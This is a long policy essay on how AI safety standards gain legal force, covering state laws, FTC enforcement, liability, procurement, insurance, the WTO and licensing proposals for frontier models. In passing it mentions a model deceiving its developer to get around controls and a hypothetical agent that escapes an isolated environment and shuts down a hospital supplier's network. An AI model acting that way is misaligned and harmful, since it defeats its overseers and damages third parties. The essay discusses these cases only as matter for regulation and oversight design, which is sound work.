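California's law requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. New York's final text follows California's closely, including on this point. A developer could write that it follows none of them and explain why. But once it states in its framework that it follows a standard, ignoring that standard breaks the law, because the law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks.

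This may be the easiest place for OpenAI's proposed standards to gain some legal force, since it needs no new law and no decision by a regulator. But the developer writes the promise, so it can remove a test it finds inconvenient from the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the $500 million gain in the earlier example.

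The state laws define incidents narrowly too. In California, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside both definitions. An international standard with better categories could help, although legislators would have to adopt them.

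Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits. This addresses a gap in the other two states, where officials mostly see what a developer decides to publish or report. As with the White House accord, the audits will be more useful if auditors can check against a shared testing standard as well as the developer's own framework.

Two California bills deal with the people who check AI systems. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence if somebody sued over harm from its model. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, from the same year, would make AI auditors register with a state agency and meet rules on independence. Neither bill would give anyone the power to block a release. Companies would value the legal defence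 in SB 813, but if a certifier had been careless, it would make compensation harder for injured people to win.

A legislature can also restrict releases without creating a licence. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and faced penalties if they got it wrong. The final text, after negotiations with the governor, left out the ban.

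### Routes through existing law

A standard can also have legal consequences where no AI law mentions it. Each of the following ways this can happen depends on a condition that may not be met.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. The Cato Institute argues that public commitments let the FTC punish laboratories that break them, and that this is how the White House accord would be enforced. The promise has to be specific enough to be false and has to matter to customers. "We run this test before every release" qualifies more easily than "we maintain robust controls". The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

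In a negligence lawsuit, a widely accepted standard can serve as evidence of reasonable care, but the victim must also show that the defendant's failure to follow it caused the harm. Following a standard is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, the court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tugs had none. A frontier developer could likewise lose a case despite following a weak standard used across its industry.

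The Cato Institute suggests that courts might come to treat the accord's commitments as industry custom, which would then apply to new laboratories that never signed. It adds that this would take time, because somebody has to bring a case. Victims will get help somewhat sooner under European law. The EU's new product liability directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court presumes that the product is defective. Breaching a voluntary standard does not by itself create this presumption.

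Governments buy a lot of software, and they can write a standard into the contract. The US Defense Department already requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a cybersecurity standard from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. A supplier that knowingly makes a false claim about compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's losses. This approach works only if the developer wants the contract and the government is willing to buy elsewhere. Officials who think one company's model is much better than the rest may prefer to waive the condition.

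Insurers can require developers to run tests before covering them, or offer lower premiums to those that do. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s, because faulty wiring was costing them money. Those insurers could learn from many fires, but insurers today have little data on catastrophes involving AI, so they may exclude such risks from their policies. A developer with enough cash can also do without cover unless its customers or the law require it.

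The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulations' aims. In 2002 Peru used this rule to win a case against the EU, which had ignored an international standard on the labelling of sardines. The rule does not oblige any country to regulate AI, but it would push those that do towards the same standard.

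The rule may not apply to AI models. The agreement covers goods, so it could apply to the software in a robot or a medical scanner. A chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's agreement on services gives international standards a much smaller role. Lawyers disagree about how to classify downloaded software, which could include open models.

A text from CAISI and its partners might also fail to count as an international standard. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an international standards body must be open to relevant organisations from all WTO members, and that a group countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. A standard that China had no right to help write would be vulnerable to the same objection, while one developed through ISO and IEC would be much safer. Enforcement has weakened in any case, because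 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019.

### A skipped test

Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion sells its models in Europe and the United States. Its published framework says it follows an international testing standard, which includes a test of whether a model can escape from an isolated environment. In March it releases a model without running that test, in order to meet a launch date. In June an agent built on that model breaks into a hospital supplier's network and shuts it down.

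| Route | Earliest moment | What could happen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | March, before release, if it knows | Interim order to keep the model off the market; later an evaluation, a recall or a fine of up to $600 million | The missing test amounts to a breach of the Act |
| Government buyer | March, before accepting the model | Refusal, cancellation or a claim for false statements | The contract names the standard |
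| California's attorney general | After release | Up to $1 million per violation | Somebody discovers that the developer departed from its framework |
| Independent auditor in Illinois | The next annual audit | A finding that the test is missing | The auditor compares test records with the framework |
| FTC | After release | An order, with penalties if the developer breaks it | The claim was specific and mattered to customers |
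| Insurer | The next renewal, or the claim in June | A higher premium, or refusal to pay | The policy required the test |
| Civil court | After June | Damages to the supplier | The test would probably have revealed the problem |
| WTO | Never | Nothing against the developer | Only governments can bring cases, against other governments |

Only the Commission and the government buyer could act before the launch, and both would have to know that the test was missing. The developer's report to the AI Office might reveal this. If the developer conceals it in the report, that is a second offence, which an employee could expose through the Commission's whistleblower channel. Under a prior-approval rule, the official would have asked for the test result, and the launch would have waited for it.

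If the developer had never claimed to follow the standard, the FTC would have no broken promise to act on, and California could punish the developer only for breaking its framework in some other way. The duty under the AI Act and the supplier's lawsuit would remain. Enforcement that depends on promises can therefore make an honest developer reluctant to promise much, unless the law also sets a minimum.

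### Late action and private lawmaking

The example supports the objection that most of these routes act after the harm. Defenders can reply that the prospect of a large lawsuit gives a developer a reason to run the test beforehand. Most law on dangerous activities relies partly on this kind of deterrence. The reply holds if the developer can pay for the damage and expects to be found out. It is much weaker for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

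Regulators can impose some duties before a model's release without requiring approval. They can require a test and a signed statement that it took place. Releasing a model without the test is then an offence, even if nobody is hurt. Regulators can also inspect during training. The EU's interim measures go further, but the Commission has yet to use them on a general-purpose model, and it would need to notice the danger within days.

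The other objection is that private committees would in effect write the law. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that sits on some of these committees, reports that company representatives fill most of the seats, because taking part requires time and technical knowledge that public-interest groups rarely have. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission how open and inclusive the process for AI standards is. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them, which makes it harder to describe them as mere technical advice.

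The Commission replies that it decides what to ask for, checks the resulting standard, and can refuse to cite it. Companies can comply in another way, and authorities can still challenge a company that followed the standard. Some outsiders do take part in standards work. ANEC, which represents European consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

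These safeguards depend on the Commission having enough expertise to notice when a committee has written a weak test. Delays can also weaken them. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip its final vote if national members had supported it at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the enquiry will go into the next version. A standard may therefore gain legal force with a loophole that a consumer group had already spotted at the enquiry stage.

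## The case for licensing or approval, and the objections

In the example of the skipped test, most authorities could act only after the agent had shut down the hospital supplier's network. Supporters of licensing want an official to be able to refuse the release beforehand. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some releases could cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Developers have reason to release models too early.
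3. Penalties after the fact come too late or are too small.
4. An authority can tell safe models from unsafe ones well enough.

### Harm that nobody can undo

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives three reasons to expect severe harm from some models. A developer may not know everything its model can do. Safeguards that worked in testing may fail against determined attackers. Models also spread. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them online in breach of Meta's terms.

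Harm is hard to undo once a model or its effects have spread, so the premise is strongest for open models, stolen models, and harms that continue without the model, such as an engineered disease. It is weaker for closed models, which can be switched off, although that doesn't reverse an attack that has already happened.

Nobody knows how likely such a disaster is. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing might be too burdensome for the models of the time. They wanted to reserve it for the riskiest AI activities, and only where other rules seemed inadequate. By June 2026 Dario Amodei thought biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). No model has yet caused a catastrophe, so an authority would have no past disaster to learn from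 when judging what a model could do.

### Early releases and late penalties

The delay game shows why a developer might ship early even if it would prefer everyone to wait. The pauses of 2026 show that developers sometimes do wait, but the premise holds if even one does not. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's similar point that a single company backing out of voluntary commitments can endanger the public.

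Investors may add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Shareholders who fear a disaster might reward caution, but they will notice lost sales much sooner than the benefit of avoiding an accident.

Even a very rich company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that even billion-dollar fines would be enough on their own, and wants officials to be able to force compliance.

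Officials don't need a licensing system to order a model off the market. The European Commission can do so after release if it sees an urgent risk. Licensing therefore adds most where the damage would come before officials noticed, or where they could not recall the model. These are the worst cases, though there are fewer of them than supporters of licensing sometimes suggest.

### How good the tests have to be

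An authority with imperfect tests will approve some dangerous models and refuse some safe ones. A rough calculation shows when approval is still worthwhile. Suppose that 2% of new frontier models would each do $100 billion of damage before anyone could withdraw them, and that the tests catch half of these but fail 10% of the safe models. Suppose also that refusing a safe model costs society $5 billion, and that waiting for test results costs $300 million per model.

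For each model tested, the authority prevents an average of $1 billion in damage (2% × 50% × $100 billion). Wrong refusals cost $490 million (98% × 10% × $5 billion) and delay adds $300 million, so approval is narrowly worthwhile at a total cost of $790 million. If the tests caught only 30% of dangerous models instead of 50%, the benefit would fall to $600 million, less than the cost. But if the damage were $200 billion, approval would be worthwhile even with the weaker tests.

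These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable figures for the share of dangerous models or the damage they would do. The calculation also leaves out the false confidence that an official pass can create. Still, it shows that "well enough" depends on the stakes. A mediocre test may justify holding back a model that could help start a pandemic, but not one that might produce a lot of spam.

Today's tests are a weak basis for licensing or approval, since a model's score can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating or which harness they use. Some abilities also appear only after release. Anderljung and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that a nonsense word made it malfunction. Customers can also add abilities by connecting a model to new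 tools or training it further on their own data.

An authority could respond by approving releases in stages, starting with a limited number of users, and by reviewing its decision as people find new uses for the model. This would reveal some surprises before they could affect everyone. It would not help with an open model, because nobody can restrict or recall the model after its first public release.

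The case for licensing or approval is fairly strong for a small class of models that could do catastrophic damage quickly. Its weakest claim is that officials can recognise those models in advance.

### National licensing

Anderljung and colleagues propose a national system with safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. They think self-regulation probably won't be enough for frontier models, but that it is useful groundwork for formal rules.

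Under a deployment licence, a developer would need permission to release a new frontier model widely. It would have to show that it met a set of safety standards, and could lose the licence if it stopped meeting them. A development licence would apply earlier, and could require a developer to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

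Controls on research are less common than controls on sales, but there are precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions. Laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow rules on handling them, and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues also say that before a government turns to strict enforcement, it should have sound test methods, a way to update its requirements, and enough expert staff to challenge companies' claims. To reduce the risk of regulatory capture, they suggest a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated.

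Amodei now wants something close to this. In June he proposed that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks, with the FAA as his example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. On 30 November he set out five rules for federal legislation, which InfoCom and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe:

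- Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
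- Officials could stop the training or use of a model that passed certain capability limits without matching progress on safeguards.

Anthropic plans to try out a 14-day waiting period of its own, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants in law. This illustrates the premise about early release, since a company may sincerely want a long delay for everyone and still accept only a short one while its competitors don't have to wait.

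A state can also license testers without licensing developers. Two California bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law on 9 September, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). As enacted, SB 813 has a state agency set criteria for designating independent evaluators. From 2029, only auditors on AB 1405's register may carry out the audits that law covers. These laws could supply the qualified testers that a later licensing system would need.

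### Certifying countries instead of companies

A national licence applies only within one country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries by checking whether their regulation met agreed minimum standards. Each country's own regulator would deal with the developers, so governments would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would learn their companies' secrets.

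Countries in the scheme would ban imports of products containing AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling advanced chips to those countries. Certification could depend on having these bans in law, so a country that stopped enforcing them would lose its own access to the market. The penalties would therefore apply unless governments acted together to stop them, so punishing a rule-breaker would not require the joint action it usually does.

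The scheme borrows from three existing bodies, which deal with aviation, shipping and financial crime. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is the clearest example of an international standard that works through national licences:

1. ICAO adopts minimum standards on matters such as aircraft safety and pilot training.
2. Each member country writes them into its own law, or tells ICAO where its rules differ.
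3. The national authority licenses its pilots and airlines and certifies its aircraft. ICAO licenses nobody.
4. Other countries must recognise the pilots' licences and aircraft certificates if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum.
5. ICAO audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and publishes serious failings.
6. Other countries can restrict flights by airlines from a country that falls short.

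In 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious faults in the way Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines. The FAA lowered Thailand's safety rating that December, which prevented its airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand created a new regulator and began recertifying its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. ICAO had no power to ground Thai aircraft, but its findings mattered because Thailand could withhold licences from its airlines and other countries could refuse their flights.

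Under International Maritime Organization rules, the country where a ship is registered issues its safety certificates, and officials in foreign ports can inspect the ship and detain it. Shipowners can register in a country with lax supervision, so port inspections are an important second check. The Financial Action Task Force writes legally non-binding recommendations against money laundering. It also publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries more cautiously. This is encouraging for voluntary international standards, but banks take the recommendations seriously largely because they are licensed and supervised by national authorities.

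OpenAI compared its proposed standards to aviation standards, but ICAO's standards would have much less effect if each airline decided whether to follow them.

AI would also be harder to stop at a border than an airliner. A foreign model can reach users over the internet, and a company could use one to design a product without leaving a trace in it. The import ban would work best on large companies that openly sell access to their models, and worst on products made with undisclosed help from a foreign model.

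### An agency with control over chips

Belfield (2024) bases his argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* on the supply of computing power. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. He estimates that regulators would need to watch only five to ten big companies worldwide.

His system would gradually become stricter. Developers would first have to notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually get approval before starting. Auditors could detect secret training by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run. Regulators would also use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models.

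An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would promote access to AI and monitor compliance with common safeguards. Under a separate agreement, a country would have to comply with those safeguards to import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

| Proposal | Who needs permission | What officials could refuse | Main pressure to comply |
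|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Developers | Wide release, and possibly development | Loss of the licence |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Developers | Training, internal use or release of unsafe models | Federal law |
| Trager and colleagues | Countries | Certification of a country's rules | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| Belfield | Developers and countries | Training runs, releases and chip imports | Loss of advanced chips |

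Chip controls would affect developers earlier than an import ban would, because a company that cannot train a model has nothing to export. But the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need large concentrations of chips. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make his proposals much less attractive. An import rule also would not cover chips that a country has already bought.

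### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI once favoured licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for approving frontier models, notes that Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing requirements. In June 2026 he went to Washington to argue against requiring developers to get government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

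| 2026 | OpenAI's proposal | Would it be binding? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | CAISI must evaluate the most capable US models | Yes, by federal law | The developer; CAISI could only recommend changes |
| 9 September | Federal safety rules for frontier developers | Yes, by federal law | Unclear |
| 21 September | International technical standards | Each country decides | Each country decides |
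| 30 November | Shared capability limits, with proof of safeguards before passing them | Not specified | Not specified |

The June proposal calls for compulsory testing without approval, which is reading (b) of "without licensing". The international standards of 21 September fit reading (a), which leaves each country free to add a licence. The two are compatible because the June proposal concerns only American law. In June OpenAI also wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to do the testing, while the White House had put the National Security Agency in charge (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026).

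The 9 September proposal is harder to classify. The Next Web describes it as including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which could mean either that a developer only has to complete the evaluation, as in the June position, or that the model has to pass it. The second would be an approval requirement, which OpenAI opposed in June.

The November proposal raises the same problem more sharply. It grew out of an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to commit to not crossing common limits until they could better monitor and understand their models. He gave no figure for the first limit and no date, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed their series of thresholds, the first of which would focus on whether developers could still monitor a model's behaviour, People Matters reported.

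Whether this amounts to approval depends on who judges a developer's safeguards. If the developer or an industry body does, the proposal is reading (c) with a better measure. If a government does, and can penalise a developer for going ahead after it finds the safeguards inadequate, the proposal is an approval requirement. It would be stricter than pre-release approval in one way, because it would apply before the developer built the more powerful system.

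All four proposals are therefore consistent only if no government can refuse approval. If OpenAI wants a government to judge the safeguards, it has moved away from its June position and back towards what Altman supported in 2023. The company could clarify its position by stating who would judge the safeguards and what would happen to a developer that ignored the decision.

### Immature tests and delay

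Critics of licensing can object that a law based on today's tests might force developers to satisfy a bad measure for years. Anderljung and colleagues share this worry and warn that rushed rules could even burden research that makes AI more reliable. The usual remedy is for the law to require adequate safeguards and let an agency update the tests. This keeps the tests current but gives officials more discretion. Lawmakers could limit approval at first to the dangers that testers understand best and add others as the methods improve.

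Delay can harm the public as well as the developer. People who defend computer networks need strong models too, and attackers may already have them. A 90-day review would take up half the commercial life of a model that leads its competitors for six months. Mowshowitz would accept compulsory evaluation if it had a time limit and did not by itself block a release. Under an approval rule, lawmakers would also have to decide whether a developer may release a model if the regulator has not responded by the deadline. American drug trials may go ahead in that situation.

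A sensible compromise would be a short deadline for approval, which officials could extend once for a stated reason, with early access for trusted defenders in the meantime. This would be more burdensome than a voluntary test, but most models would reach the public after a few weeks, and officials could spend their time on the doubtful ones.

### Large companies and political favour

Licensing rules may favor the companies that can afford to comply. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* makes this point about a milder rule, the compulsory government testing in OpenAI's blueprint, which large, well-funded companies would find easier to handle. Anderljung and colleagues agree that regulation can make established companies more powerful, and suggest subsidies for smaller ones.

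Belfield answers that a high threshold of computing power would exempt small companies, and that any company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for the paperwork. This is convincing as long as dangerous models are expensive to train. If a small company found a cheap way to build one, a rule based on computing power would not cover it, while a rule based on capability would cover it and impose the full burden on the company. No threshold could then protect both the public and small competitors.

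A government that can refuse to approve a model can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. This worry is realistic after the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials were to approve access to the preview customer by customer. Mowshowitz fears that a federal government that controls AI rules might enforce them selectively. His post also quotes Dean Ball, the former White House staffer who writes Hyperdimensional, who thinks that unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from turning into a licensing system.

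Supporters of licensing can reply that the government already has this power. A good licensing law would make officials publish their criteria, decide by a deadline, give reasons and defend their decision in court if the developer appealed. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. But the law would also give officials a permanent, routine power over every release, and a company that needs their approval again in six months might hesitate to sue. The case for licensing is therefore much stronger in a country with independent regulators and quick courts.

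### Open models from abroad

An American licence requirement cannot stop a developer in another country from publishing a model's weights. The US government could ban companies from selling or hosting the model, and The Decoder expects that even compulsory testing could shut some Chinese open models out of the US market. Criminals would still download these models, while law-abiding American companies would lose access to cheap models that their foreign competitors could use.

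Amodei's response is to limit what Chinese developers can build. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and do more to stop companies from training their models on the outputs of other companies' models. He argues that a secure lead would give American developers room to be careful. Such controls could slow Chinese developers but would also make it harder to get China to agree to a common standard.

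A licence can still give the public time to protect itself. Anderljung and colleagues found in 2023 that other developers usually matched or improved on a new result within one or two years, and the gap may well be shorter now. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in licensed companies, the public has that long to repair software or prepare vaccines. The benefit disappears if a licensed company's weights leak, which is one reason to include security requirements in the licence. It is also much smaller if the licence doesn't cover the leading developer.

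### Harm before release

Requiring approval before release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which came from models still in testing. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this weakness in 2023. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers often use models internally or give them to paid testers first. Some developers may sell only the inventions a model produces and never release the model itself.

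This is a good objection to pre-release approval but not to every kind of licence. A development licence could cover training and internal use, and so could Belfield's approval of training runs and the first and last of Amodei's rules. His waiting period would also address recursive self-improvement, since a developer could not immediately use a new model to develop the next one.

The drawback of requiring approval is that government would become much more deeply involved in research. Developers train many experimental models for every one they sell, and an official who had to approve them all would know little about most of them. Approval would have to be limited to the largest training runs and the riskiest internal uses, with general rules and inspections for the rest. UA.News reports that Anthropic delayed its next big training run but let smaller experiments continue, and a law could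 make a similar distinction.

Some politicians think even these controls would be too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Under a ban, officials would not have to judge each model's safeguards, but they would still need a test to decide which models were too powerful.

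### American opposition to global rules

Any international scheme also has to deal with the US government. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to coordinate on safety, but the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

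Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin without the rest. But if the United States stayed out, the members would have to exclude American AI from their markets, and few governments would be willing to give it up. Belfield's plan depends on the United States even more, because it builds on American export controls.

Another country could require a licence for models sold on its territory, and Congress could do the same in the United States, because a national licence would not be "globalist". Business Standard expects the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections to renew efforts to pass AI safety rules, though Trump could veto a bill and has opposed broad restrictions on development.

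Trump's position is the best practical argument for OpenAI's approach. His administration might accept technical standards if an American agency leads the work and no country has to enforce them, but it has flatly rejected any stronger international measures. A later government could attach legal duties to the same standards.

### What a licence needs from a standard

All these schemes would need agreed standards. To get the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues propose, a developer would have to show that it met the standards. Trager and colleagues' scheme would begin certifying countries only once governments agreed on minimum rules, and Belfield expects risk assessors to use the work of NIST and the European standards bodies. If Congress created a licence for frontier models now, officials would have nothing comparable to the FAA's evacuation rule for deciding how well a model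 must resist misuse. They would have to rely on their own judgement, which developers could neither predict nor easily challenge.

Standards can be written without a licensing system. ISO and IEC published their management standard for AI without one, and engineers wrote the internet's protocols without first settling who would enforce them. Developers and institutes can therefore agree on how to test an agent or classify an incident while governments are still debating approval. Such a standard may be of little use against a developer that ignores it, but a licensing authority would need a very similar one to start from.
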